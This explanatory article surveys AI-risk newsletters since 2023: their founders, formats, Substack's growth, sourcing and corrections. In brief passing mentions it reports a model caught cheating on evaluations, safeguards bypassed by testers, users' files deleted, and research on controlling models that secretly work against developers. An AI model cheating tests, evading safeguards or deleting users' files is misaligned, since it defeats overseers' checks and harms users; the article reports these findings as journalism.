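# Newsletters and Substack commentary on AI risk and frontier AI since 2023

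## What are AI-risk newsletters, and what came before them?

An AI-risk newsletter is a regular email publication, usually also posted on the web, in which writers report or argue about harms from advanced artificial intelligence and policies for preventing them. Some come from institutions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter* every two weeks and tells readers they need no technical background. Others come from newsrooms, such as *Transformer*, or from single writers, such as Jack Clark's *Import AI* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Many are weekly digests, in which writers group AI news under several headings and comment on it. Each separately headed story in an issue is called an item.

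Most newsletters about AI fall outside this definition. Trade and business newsletters serve people who build with the technology, sell it or invest in it. *The Machine Learning Engineer Newsletter*, a weekly for engineers who run machine-learning systems, led its 6 September 2026 issue with the benchmark scores of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, then covered engineering practice at Netflix and a new version of the data tool Polars. The Center for AI Safety covered the same model nine days later, below a lead story about a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, a rival AI company, and the public attention it brought to AI risk. The boundary is not sharp. Import AI often covers chips and training methods, but it belongs here because Clark also discusses what the research could mean for society.

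A news site differs from a newsletter more in form than in subject. Its editors publish each story when it is ready, and readers come to the site, whereas a newsletter writer chooses and ranks the stories and sends them to readers as one issue. (Transformer is both a newsroom and a newsletter.) On LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, any member can post at any time and other members vote on the result. *Newsletters*, a reference entry by Multicore and Shah on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, defines newsletters as "collected summaries of recent events, posts, and academic papers". This definition fits digests well but leaves out newsletters whose issues carry a single essay or translation.

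### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was frontier AI in 2020, and GPT-6 Astra was in September 2026.

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of a society. Writers also call the most extreme case, the risk of human extinction, "existential risk" or "x-risk". Some of the feared harms would come from people misusing AI, for instance to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and others from an AI system that its developers could no longer control.

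Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes it as steering machine-learning systems and treats it as one of four safety problems, alongside withstanding hazards, identifying hazards and reducing the hazards of deployment. Alignment can fail through proxy gaming. Developers often cannot measure the goal they care about, so they train a system on a measurable stand-in, and a capable system may learn to score higher on the stand-in while doing worse at the goal. ML Safety Newsletter's *MLSN #1* reports that researchers have observed this in simulations of traffic control, COVID response and blood-glucose control.

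A system card, or model card, is a document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, its safety tests and any misbehaviour that testers observed. In the first days after a release, it is often the most detailed account of the model available to outside writers.

### How Substack works

Many AI-risk newsletters run on Substack, a platform where writers publish free or paid newsletters and recommend one another's publications to readers. Readers can subscribe for free by entering an email address. Substack emails each new post to subscribers and publishes it on the web, alongside an archive of earlier issues. Anyone can read the free posts there without subscribing.

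Writers may also sell paid subscriptions and decide what paying subscribers get, while Substack takes a share of each payment. The ML Safety Newsletter, a digest of research papers, has only free issues, according to its page on Reletter, a newsletter directory. Clark lets paying subscribers of Import AI comment on posts and read special essays early, and plans to open some of those essays to everyone later. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, sends every subscriber the same issues of his ChinAI Newsletter and asks those who can afford it to pay. In ChinAI's fourth-anniversary issue, he called this a tipping model and compared it to those of the Guardian and Wikipedia.

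Substack shows readers the newsletters a writer recommends and lets them subscribe from the list. The Center for AI Safety recommends four: its own ML Safety Newsletter ("for highly technical safety news"); ControlAI, whose writers describe their work as keeping humanity in control; AI Frontiers, which publishes expert debate on the effects of AI; and Risto Uuk's EU AI Act Newsletter. All four deal with the risks or regulation of AI, so a reader who follows the recommendations will mostly find more writers with the same concerns.

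Comments appear below the post on its web page, and the writer decides whether all subscribers or only paying ones may leave them. Someone who reads the issue by email has to click through to the page to see the comments.

### The newsletters before 2023

Newsletters on AI risk existed before Substack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, was publishing one by August 2016 (MIRI, 2016). Issue 125 came out in March 2026, according to *Alignment Research Feed*, a website that collects new writing on AI safety. It consisted largely of the institute's own news.

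Import AI began in that same month of 2016. Clark (2016), in *Import AI*, filled the first issue, dated 1 August, with eight short notes, most of them on research. Only one concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In it, Clark joked that the institute's greatest achievement of the past year was inventing the term "Vingean Reflection", which refers to how an agent might reason about another agent smarter than itself. Clark had reported on technology for The Register and Bloomberg, and he later became policy director of OpenAI and then a co-founder of Anthropic. On his personal page, *About*, he gives his aim as making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to large numbers of people. By 20 April 2026 he had reached issue 454, an average of about nine issues every ten weeks for almost a decade.

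Rohin Shah wrote for a much narrower audience. As a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, he summarised each week's alignment research in emails to his colleagues, then made the emails public as the Alignment Newsletter. The first issue went out on 9 April 2018, to Shah and one test recipient. Each issue summarised new papers and posts and gave Shah's opinion of them. He thought the opinions were probably the key feature, because people who write up a result tend to think it important. He also kept every summary in a public spreadsheet and suggested that readers treat the weekly email as a log of changes to it.

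Shah wrote for technical safety researchers and did not explain their jargon. After a year he had 889 subscribers, though he thought safety and policy researchers could account for only 100 to 200 of them. To find out who the rest were, he drew 25 names at random, as he describes in Shah (2019), *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. Six were researchers with no public interest in existential risk, four were people in the community around that subject, and five were people he could not easily find. The others included students, staff of AI start-ups and AI researchers sympathetic to the cause. The sample is too small to give exact proportions, but it shows that a specialist digest had readers well outside its field more than three years before ChatGPT.

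Each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work, most of it Shah's. In September 2019 he started offering to pay his helpers, and CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarisers. This got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule, but by the time of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), over half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries and he was writing most of the text again. He was also covering fewer papers, explaining each at greater length, and choosing them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned readers that this made the newsletter a poorer overview of the field. In *Alignment Newsletter #172*, which came out after a gap of several months, Shah explained that he had been busy and a little tired of writing it, and said he could not commit to a weekly schedule again.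 The last issue in the newsletter's LessWrong archive is number 173, which the audio edition, *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, dates to 21 July 2022.

ChinAI started in the same spring as the Alignment Newsletter. Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford who led work on China for a research programme on AI governance, wanted to correct an imbalance. Ding (2019) observed in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that Chinese outlets translated and analysed important Western AI news within a day or two, while English-speaking readers saw little of what Chinese writers published. He thought this was one reason why Western observers overrated Chinese AI. In one essay he drew on, the investor Li Guofei reported from interviews with insiders that the internet company Tencent's algorithms still profiled users imprecisely, because its departments did not share customer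 data. Ding also translated writing on catastrophic risk, and *ChinAI Newsletter #14* is devoted entirely to an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. In June 2026, the archive of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* had reached number 361.

The newsletter policy.ai served government staff and others who follow security policy. Alex Friedland wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its earliest archived issues date from around the start of 2020 and cover topics such as export controls, Pentagon contracts and the use of location data against the coronavirus. Catastrophic risk was a small part of its coverage. In Friedland's last issue, dated 13 November 2025, the four main stories covered OpenAI's restructuring, the Pentagon's purchasing rules, a programme for AI exports and nine government supercomputers,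 while a public call to pause work on superintelligence got a single link (Friedland, 2025). CSET announced a holiday break and a return in 2026, but by July 2026 no new issue had appeared on the newsletter's page.

Dan Hendrycks, the first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, started the ML Safety Newsletter in 2021. He wrote for machine-learning researchers, many of whom had no particular interest in safety, and stuck to experimental results that they could judge by their own standards. The first issue sorted new papers under the four problems from that paper. One item reported that larger language models repeated common human misconceptions more often than smaller ones. Hendrycks planned to publish monthly, but the 19th issue came out in March 2026, an average of about one issue every three months.

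### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four months after the last Alignment Newsletter. Until then, most of these writers had addressed professional readers, and research papers supplied much of their material. Headlines seldom named existing AI products. Shah gave descriptive titles to his last 120 issues, but only four titles in the archive in Shah (2018), *Alignment Newsletter*, name an AI system that existed at the time. Two name GPT-3, one names GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, and one names OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2.

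ChatGPT let people who had never read a machine-learning paper use an AI model themselves. Readers could now test a writer's claims about a model by using it, and many wanted to know whether they should worry. Writers also gained subjects that readers could follow without technical training, such as product launches, company disputes and proposed laws.

The Center for AI Safety, which by then published Hendrycks's newsletter, made the change by starting a second publication. *MLSN #9*, from the spring of 2023, was still for researchers, with items on how a language model's predictions change from layer to layer and on ways to verify large training runs. Its opening lines also pointed readers to the new, non-technical AI Safety Newsletter. The titles of that newsletter's first four issues, as the Center listed them on a discussion forum, mention AI safety in the media, policy proposals, weaponisation,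 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton talking about AI risks. The second title also mentions ChaosGPT, a program that an anonymous user had built on OpenAI's technology and told to destroy humanity.

Several events besides the release of ChatGPT could have persuaded writers that there was a general audience for AI risk. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. At the start of May, Hinton said publicly that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. These events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

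## How did the number of these newsletters grow after 2023, and who writes them?

The Center for AI Safety sent out *AI Safety Newsletter #1* in April 2023, within five months of ChatGPT's release. It opened with polls on what Americans thought of AI. In one, by YouGov, 46% said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Young people were more likely to say so, while men and women, and supporters of the two main parties, hardly differed.

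The Center for AI Safety's newsletter was weekly at first, with issues on four successive Tuesdays from 16 May to 6 June 2023, but the pace then dropped. The audio edition, which also includes readings of some of the Center's other texts, gained 31 episodes in 2023 and only 47 in the next two years and four months. Twice in the winter of 2025–26 more than five weeks passed between issues, and in March 2026 the Center advertised for an editor. From 21 July 2026 it published every second Tuesday, reaching issue 86 on 24 November. Overall, the newsletter has averaged two issues a month.

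Zvi Mowshowitz writes about AI on his existing blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, where he had written weekly posts about COVID-19 during the pandemic. He kept the weekly format for AI, and by November 2026 his numbered AI updates had passed 190. At one a week, the series must have begun in the first months of 2023. He also writes about housing, education, fertility and games, but on the About page he now calls it primarily a blog about AI. He usually publishes five posts a week, including the AI update.

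Transformer began as a private weekly summary of AI news, which Shakeel Hashim, a former Economist journalist, emailed for about a year to several hundred people in government, universities and nonprofits. In 2024 he opened it to everyone, with policymakers as the intended audience. He told readers he had not found another AI newsletter as quick and comprehensive as he wanted. In September 2025 he relaunched Transformer as a newsroom with reporters, editors and an opinion section, and kept the weekly briefing. Subscribers get two or three emails a week by default, and the other articles appear only on the website.

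### How much of the growth came from Substack?

Newsletters on every subject multiplied in these years. Substack had 2 million paid subscriptions in February 2023, twice as many as in November 2021, according to Quartz's *On Substack, Substack Substacks YOU*. Substack reported 4 million in November 2024 (*4 million*) and 5 million less than four months later (*5 million*). In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the New York Times had asked whether newsletters were past their peak, as the Columbia Journalism Review recalled in 2025. Meta had just closed its newsletter product, and Substack was cutting the advances it paid to writers.

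The number of people earning money on the platform rose even faster. Subscription Insider (2023) reported more than 17,000 such writers, and CJR reported over 50,000 such publications for 2025. The units differ slightly, but the number roughly tripled. A subject with no special appeal might therefore have had about three times as many newsletters earning money in 2025 as in 2023. Nobody has counted the AI newsletters in both years, so it is unclear whether they grew faster than that.

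Substack also brings writers many of their readers. Tani (2024) reported in *Substack wants to do more than just newsletters* that the platform's recommendation network was responsible for half of all subscriptions and 30% of paid ones in October 2024. Those are averages for the whole platform, and no one has published the figure for AI newsletters. The network may matter at least as much for them, because writers on AI recommend one another heavily. Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, recommends twelve publications to its subscribers, including Transformer and the newsletters of three people who once worked at OpenAI or sat on its board. But a recommendation helps only when the writer making it already has interested readers, and Substack did not create the interest in AI.

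The dates also suggest that the subject did more than the platform to start the boom. Substack added roughly a million paid subscriptions a year from late 2021 to late 2024, with no visible jump in early 2023, when the Center for AI Safety and Mowshowitz began their weekly issues. Its only sudden jump came in the winter of 2024–25, around the American presidential election, and the New York Times reported the figure of 4 million in a story about political writing on Substack.

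At least one established writer did well without Substack. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, left in January 2024 during a dispute over the platform's tolerance of extremist writers. That September he described his growth since leaving as "more honest, durable" than in 2023, in a passage Molly White quotes in *On "What I learned in year four of Platformer"*. Newton had already spent more than three years building an audience on Substack, so his case is weak evidence of how a newcomer would have fared elsewhere. Substack probably had more effect on how many AI newsletters there are, and how quickly they found readers, than on when they began.

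Substack's growth has since become harder to judge. In May 2026 it still gave its total as "more than five million" paid subscriptions, over a year after passing that mark. The media analyst Simon Owens, in *Is Substack's subscription growth slowing down?*, took this as a sign that growth was slowing. Louis Nicholls, co-founder of the newsletter company Sparkloop, replied that Substack might be waiting to announce 10 million. The figure had not changed by the end of November, when Newton (2026), in *Was 2026 'peak newsletter'?*, reviewed press reports of slowing revenue growth and executive departures at the company. Substack's finance chief denied any slowdown but would not share numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsletter Boom Under Scrutiny as Substack and Beehiiv Face Doubts* (2026).

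Newton thinks the biggest writers are doing as well as ever, and that a crowded market is now holding back new ones. *The political newsletter boom isn't over* (Kyle Tharp, 2026) reports something similar for political newsletters. Dozens of them gained tens of thousands of subscribers each in the year to June 2026, but most have grown slowly since. Tharp also expects trouble for writers who only collect other people's links, because readers can now set up AI agents to do that. The same argument applies to AI digests that offer little besides links. Someone starting a weekly AI digest in late 2026 therefore faces a harder market than Mowshowitz did in 2023.

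### Institutions

Research and advocacy organisations publish newsletters under their own names, and the staff who write them change over time. For example, Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, have signed every issue of the Center's AI Safety Newsletter since mid-June 2026, twice with Alice Blair.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, publishes a monthly newsletter, with recent issues dated 1 April, 1 May and 1 June 2026. It mixes outside news, such as a new AI law in Illinois, with reports on the institute's own campaigns. In seven of the twelve most recent issue summaries, the institute uses "our" or "we" to announce its own work, including a litigation hub, a gathering in Washington and an index that grades AI companies on safety.

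Institutions can also report on their own activities. The lead story of AI Safety Newsletter issue 86, about accusations that Anthropic has been reckless, covers a public statement that the Center for AI Safety itself organised.

Other institutional newsletters are narrower. CSET's policy.ai, which is no longer published, dealt mainly with security policy. The EU AI Act Newsletter covers only that law, from the drafting of its rules to their enforcement. Its writer, Risto Uuk, works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute.

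### Newsrooms and reporters

Transformer has the largest staff of the AI-focused newsletters in this group. It lists six people: Hashim as editor, Jasper Jackson as managing editor, an opinion editor, a head of audience and two reporters. Veronica Irwin covers policy in Washington, and Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, covers research and policy from Oakland. Jackson came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom.

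The articles Hashim chose for the relaunch included one on whether governments could stop chip smuggling by checking where chips are, one on the environmental costs of AI, and one on a California AI safety bill. Hashim took a less conventional route into the job than his colleagues. Before Transformer, he ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in a movement that has long treated AI as a major risk to humanity. He told readers about this when he opened the newsletter to the public. He has also said that he does not hide his opinions for the sake of objectivity, an approach he compares to The Economist's.

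Platformer is older and covers more topics. Newton left The Verge, a technology news site, to start it on Substack in 2020 (Newton 2022, *What I learned in my second year on Substack*). He wrote mainly about social networks and the companies that run them, and AI became a larger part of his coverage after 2022. Many issues have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so Platformer is a borderline case under the definition.

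Timothy B. Lee started Understanding AI in 2023. He had reported on technology for The Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica, and he writes mainly for readers who want to know how AI works and how it will affect the economy. He examines predictions of catastrophe seriously but has often disagreed with them.

### Single-writer digests

Import AI and Don't Worry About the Vase are the two long-running digests each written by one person. Jack Clark kept the form he had used for Import AI since 2016. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, had no such history in AI. He studied mathematics and was a professional Magic: The Gathering player and a trader before he became a full-time writer.

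Clark co-founded Anthropic and writes from inside one of the companies his readers want to know about. Mowshowitz works for none of these companies and relies on public documents, other people's posts and conversations with sources. He says he now considers himself a journalist, though his rules are more generous to sources than usual. For example, a source may declare a remark off the record after making it, as long as he has not already published it. He also asks people who are unhappy with how he has represented them to write to him, and offers to correct the online version.

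### Researchers and former lab staff

This group grew quickly from late 2024, and many of its members came from OpenAI. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser there, resigned in October 2024 and explained on his Substack that he wanted more freedom to publish. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company for four years, left around the same time and started a newsletter called Clear-Eyed AI. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI's governance team earlier in 2024, and later founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human researchers within a few years. The project's newsletter follows up on the forecast and revises it.

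Helen Toner, who works on policy at CSET, writes Rising Tide, a newsletter she describes as "intermittent thoughts" on the transition to extremely advanced AI. She was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned days later.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, study how developers could use an AI model safely even if it were secretly working against them. They write about this on a Substack under the group's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris. Much of it is technical, as the old Alignment Newsletter was, but the researchers present their own work instead of summarising other people's.

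Most of these writers publish when they have something to say rather than on a fixed day. They are useful to readers largely because of what they learned inside the companies or in their research. Several also know one another, and the recommendations on Substack reflect this. Forethought's list of recommendations includes Toner, Brundage, Kokotajlo and Shlegeris.

### Sceptics and critics

Writers in this group doubt something the other groups tend to assume, but otherwise have little in common. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, started their newsletter in 2022 as AI Snake Oil, alongside a book of the same name about AI products that do not work. In 2025 they renamed it AI as Normal Technology, after an essay in which they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did.

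Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is harder to classify. He is sceptical of AI companies' promises and has argued for years, in Marcus on AI and elsewhere, that language models alone will not lead to general intelligence. But he also worries about what the companies might do, wants governments to regulate AI strictly, and signed the 2023 pause letter.

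Brian Merchant, formerly the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times, writes Blood in the Machine, which is mostly about how employers' use of AI affects their workers. He named it after his book on the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote a book on how the press turned against technology companies, writes AI Panic. She criticises the movement that warns of human extinction from AI and tracks its organisations, money and influence on the media.

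Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Forethought recommends any of the four. Merchant's readers, in turn, might never come across Redwood Research, since he writes about current harms and Redwood studies harms that have not happened yet.

### Who is missing, and why nobody has a full count

All eighteen publications in these five groups are in English, and nearly all of their writers live in the United States or Britain. At Transformer, four of the six staff work in England and two in America. None of the eighteen is based in Asia, Africa or Latin America. One newsletter covers Europe's main AI law, but its author writes for an international, English-speaking audience.

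Much of the debate about AI in other countries takes place in forms that a search for newsletters will miss. For example, Chinese writers publish a great deal on WeChat, a messaging app whose public accounts work much like newsletters but don't use email. Jeffrey Ding translates some of this writing in ChinAI. Even a careful search that starts from English-language recommendations would mostly find more newsletters in English.

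No organisation keeps a register of AI-risk newsletters, and Substack's rankings can't replace one. Its technology ranking has only 25 places, which AI-risk newsletters compete for with those on start-ups and venture capital. The rankings also omit newsletters published elsewhere, such as Platformer, which Newton moved to Ghost, a nonprofit publishing service, and those on Beehiiv or their writers' own websites. Some newsletters go only to a private list, as Transformer did for its first year.

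Even a single newsletter can be hard to count. The AI Safety Newsletter is published as emails, web pages, forum posts and a podcast. In mid-May 2026 the podcast had 78 episodes, but the latest numbered issue in it was 72. The Center for AI Safety entry on LessWrong still describes the newsletter as weekly, years after it slowed down. Mowshowitz's blog began before AI became its main subject, so anyone counting newsletters would have to decide whether to date it from his first post or his first AI update.

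At least eight of the eighteen newsletters began after ChatGPT's release. That is a sign of growth, but it doesn't give a growth rate, because the eighteen are newsletters that people still read or cite in 2026. The count leaves out any that started in the rush of 2023 and closed a year later, because they have dropped out of the recommendation lists.

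## How is a weekly issue put together?

At 200 words a minute, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter takes about twelve minutes to read. Mowshowitz's weekly update from the last week of June 2026, at about 17,000 words, takes nearly an hour and a half. The two draw on much of the same news, but they differ in length because of how much of it the writers keep and how much they say about it.

### Four issues from 2026

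The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, sent on 21 July, uses most of its roughly 2,300 words to explain three stories. The first is about new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. The second covers an open letter from economists and the news that an Anthropic model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. The third describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to temporarily stop training new frontier models. The stories are followed by 21 entries, nearly all one sentence long (eight on governments, six on companies and seven on civil society), and a notice about a fellowship.

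Nearly every paragraph in the stories starts with its main point, so a reader can follow the argument by skimming the first sentences. The writers keep the detail short. In the story on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, they report that British government testers got round its safeguards within hours, that the evaluation group METR caught it cheating more than any other public model it had assessed, and that some users complained of deleted files. They give each problem a sentence or two and include OpenAI's reply where there was one.

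The Center promises that readers need no technical background, but it explains some results more fully than others. Issue 77 describes how famous the Jacobian conjecture is and how mathematicians reacted, but never states the conjecture. The Center for AI Safety (2026) had covered a similar result better seven weeks earlier, in issue 74, by explaining that the problem is how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible lie exactly one unit apart.

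In issue 74, the story on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI has ten links, including the Vatican's own text, critical posts on X, and reports in the Guardian and Politico. The next story presents a paper by the Center itself and has four links. Three lead to the Center's own papers, and none leads to a second opinion on the paper being presented.

Transformer's weekly briefing is longer and much denser. The mid-July issue, *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, has about 3,900 words. It begins with three one-sentence headlines, followed by an editorial of more than 600 words signed by Hashim. He argues that a strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot should not alarm Washington, because Moonshot admits that it trails the best American models. He also argues that the American and Chinese governments should work towards an agreement. The issue then links to two Transformer articles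 and gives a page of quotations from the week's debates.

The rest is a list of about 90 short entries, some with a line or two of detail, and then a closing meme. Companies account for 33 of the entries, government policy for 17, lobbying and campaigning for 12, people changing jobs for 11, research for 9, and recommended articles for 8.

Hashim settled on this form gradually. In the last months of 2024, according to his archive, he titled each briefing with a date and listed a few subjects beneath. From 10 January 2025 he named each briefing after one story. By April 2026 he was also opening with the three headlines and the lead story, as in Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*.

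In *Import AI 480*, Clark writes four summaries and a piece of fiction, about 2,600 words in total. The summaries cover a quantum computing proof found by an AI system, a glove from Meta that records how hands touch objects, a paper by NASA researchers on building industry on the Moon, and a start-up's attempt to train one model in two data centres about 9,000 miles apart. Each summary opens with a headline and a one-line teaser. Clark then describes what the researchers did, largely by quoting them, adds a passage labelled "Why this matters", and ends with a link to the source.

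The issue closes with a story, under the heading Tech Tales, about an AI therapist. A second machine supervises the therapist, and thousands of people spend their working lives studying the supervisor. Clark lists the story's inspirations, among them "oversight of automated systems". He occasionally departs from this pattern, as in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), which contained only a story and a lecture he had given at Oxford.

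Mowshowitz's late-June update was almost twice as long as those three issues combined. *AI #172*, from earlier the same month, has at least sixteen headed sections. It starts with uses people have found for language models, such as help with farming, and then covers cases where the models were little use. Sections on copyright, computer security, education, jobs and company finances follow, with forecasts, government testing of models and regulation later. On the About page of his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz says he hopes readers will stay for the material on catastrophic risk, but encourages them to read whichever parts they value.

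Readers can find those parts because Mowshowitz reuses his headings. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" came first in the contents list in January, June and July 2026. In that list he follows each heading with a short summary or joke and bolds the sections he considers most important.

Even at this length, the weekly update holds only part of Mowshowitz's coverage and leaves out most of what he writes about a major release. In January he decided in *AI #151* to move all news of Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic products that carry out tasks for users, into separate posts because it was crowding out everything else. In July he split one week's update in two and held GPT-5.6 back for its own post (*AI #176 Part 1*). Of the twelve posts he listed for part of April, two were weekly updates and six were about two new models.

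### What gets in and what stays out

The AI Safety Newsletter and Transformer issues cover much of the same fortnight. At least twelve of the 21 short entries in the AI Safety Newsletter also appear in some form in Transformer's briefing. Both mention New York's halt on building large data centres, Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a researcher's interviews with former Boko Haram fighters who had used chatbots to plan attacks.

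The writers gave these events very different amounts of space. Hashim made Moonshot's model his lead story, while the Center gave it one sentence. The Center led with GPT-5.6, which comes up in Transformer mainly as a comparison and in an entry about OpenAI's overloaded servers. The difference is partly due to timing. GPT-5.6 went on public sale on 9 July, so it was still recent enough for a fortnightly newsletter, but a weekly one had to find something newer.

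The choice of items also depends on the intended readers. Hashim writes for policymakers, and about a third of his entries concern government, lobbying or campaign money. They include a hearing on chip exports, a comment period for a labour survey, and the names of advisers likely to keep their posts under a new British prime minister. Very few general readers need those names, but a lobbyist in London might. The Center leaves out such details and explains fewer events at greater length.

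Clark is much freer to ignore the week's news. In November 2026 he summarised a NASA paper from 2016, and he led *Import AI 457* with an analysis of a computer virus, about twenty years old, designed to corrupt engineering calculations. He chose both because they bear on what a powerful AI system might do one day.

He also has little reason to report product launches. None of the thirteen summaries in issues 457, 473 and 480 is about the launch of a commercial model, and none of the titles of issues 449 to 458 in the Import AI (2026) archive mentions one. Released models do appear, but usually because researchers tested them. In issue 457, for example, engineers at the company Prime Intellect had OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents beat the human record in every session but had trouble thinking of new ideas.

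Jacob's Research Journal (2026), a personal blog, counted the themes in fifty issues of Clark's newsletter from March 2025 to early April 2026. Cybersecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses came up in 24 of them, and Chinese AI and decentralised training (training one model on computers in several places) in 15 each. Since one person chose the themes and did the counting, the numbers are only a rough guide. They fit the issues described above, in which Clark often returns to technologies that could spread beyond the control of a few large companies.

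Differences in format also affect counts of coverage. The Center's issue has three items and Transformer's has one, although Hashim mentions about four times as many events.

### How writers find and choose their material

The closest thing to a study of how these newsletters are put together predates the boom in AI newsletters. For *Understanding Journalists' Workflows in News Curation*, Atreja, Srinath and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten journalists between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The journalists lived in India, the United States, Britain and Italy and worked on eleven newsletters, most of them daily, with between 200 and 500,000 subscribers. None of the newsletters was about AI risk. The closest was a weekly on technology and consumer culture with 50,000 subscribers.

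Most of the journalists began with a few publishers they trusted, visiting those websites several times a day and paying attention to where editors had placed each story. They then used Google News and Twitter to find stories from publishers they would not otherwise have checked. They distrusted the ranking on both and tended to avoid stories already at the top. When something too big to ignore happened, they looked for an article with a different angle on it.

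They judged a story's reliability first by who had written it. One said he trusted the Institute for the Study of War, a research group, over most newspaper reports on the war in Ukraine. If they did not know the subject well, they checked whether the reporter had several sources and had quoted independent experts. They cut the list to a good mixture of stories and then wrote summaries or added background, though some did the writing before the cutting. One said his choices were partly "taste-based and inexplicable".

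Writers on AI also seem to do much of this, but they start from different sources. Clark tells subscribers that Import AI "runs on arXiv, cappuccinos, and feedback from readers". arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. All thirteen of his summaries in issues 457, 473 and 480 are based on research papers, reports or companies' technical posts, not news articles. He can therefore check a claim against the researchers' own account, but he depends on what they chose to publish.

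Hashim depends much more on other newsrooms. In the mid-July issue he names more than ten news outlets, including Reuters, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, and uses "reportedly" more than a dozen times. This is normal for a briefing with 90 entries, because six people could not confirm that many stories in a week. But when the original report is wrong, the entry will usually be wrong too.

None of the four writers publishes a list of the sources they check each week, though some related digests do. AINews (2026), a daily summary for people who build with AI, opened its 7 May issue by saying it had checked 12 subreddits and 544 Twitter accounts. Readers can see from these figures that the news came almost entirely from social media, but not whether the accounts were well chosen.

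Atreja and colleagues noticed that most of the journalists took the bulk of their stories from a few publishers, and suggested sending each journalist a monthly tally of the outlets they had used. Nobody has published such a tally for AI newsletters. It would be particularly useful here because these writers recommend and quote one another. In the mid-July briefing, for instance, Hashim quotes Miles Brundage and cites Steven Adler and the AI Futures Project, all of whom also write newsletters.

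### Summaries, quotations and opinions

The journalists in the 2022 interviews mostly added context to other people's reporting. Writers on AI often also tell readers what to conclude. Hashim keeps most of his opinions in the signed editorial, and his short entries are largely factual, apart from the occasional remark, such as that a hearing "got rather feisty". The Center tends to put its opinions at the end of a story. For example, it ends its story on economists and mathematicians in issue 77 by suggesting that AI's effects may be closer to the more optimistic forecasts of its power if progress continues.

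Clark gives his own view under "Why this matters", and it can go far beyond the paper. Meta's researchers built their glove to collect data on how people handle objects. Clark imagines a rogue AI system paying people to wear the gloves so that it could direct their hands and learn from them. He says he is not endorsing such a future, but has found it helpful to ask of each paper how an AI might use it. The label shows where Clark's own comments begin, though a reader who skips the quotations could still think that Meta's researchers had discussed this danger. In two of the four summaries in issue 480, much or all of the passage under the label is more quotation.

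Mowshowitz mixes the two throughout, quoting someone and then replying. According to his technical notes, he also edits the quotations: he fixes obvious typing errors, changes paragraph breaks, turns passages into numbered lists, and shortens text, marking the cuts with an ellipsis. Sometimes he adds a paraphrase in square brackets to supply missing context. He does not usually mark the other changes, and he advises readers to check the original when the exact words matter.

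### Corrections

Mowshowitz tells readers that he often corrects posts after publication, so the website is a better place to find an accurate version than the email, which cannot be changed once sent. If someone he has written about considers a mistake important, he will also print a correction in a later post so that people who read only the emails can see it.

He tries to show how far he trusts the source of each claim, and he flags or leaves out very doubtful claims. He says full fact-checking would take too much time for a free newsletter that has to come out quickly. He is not sure whether he makes too many errors or too few, since making fewer would slow his posts.

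Some of his corrections concern emphasis rather than facts. In *AI #127*, from the summer of 2025, he revisited his coverage of the American government's AI Action Plan. He now thought that he and others had not made clear enough how bad they found the plan's rhetoric, and that readers might have taken the rhetoric for an agreed view.

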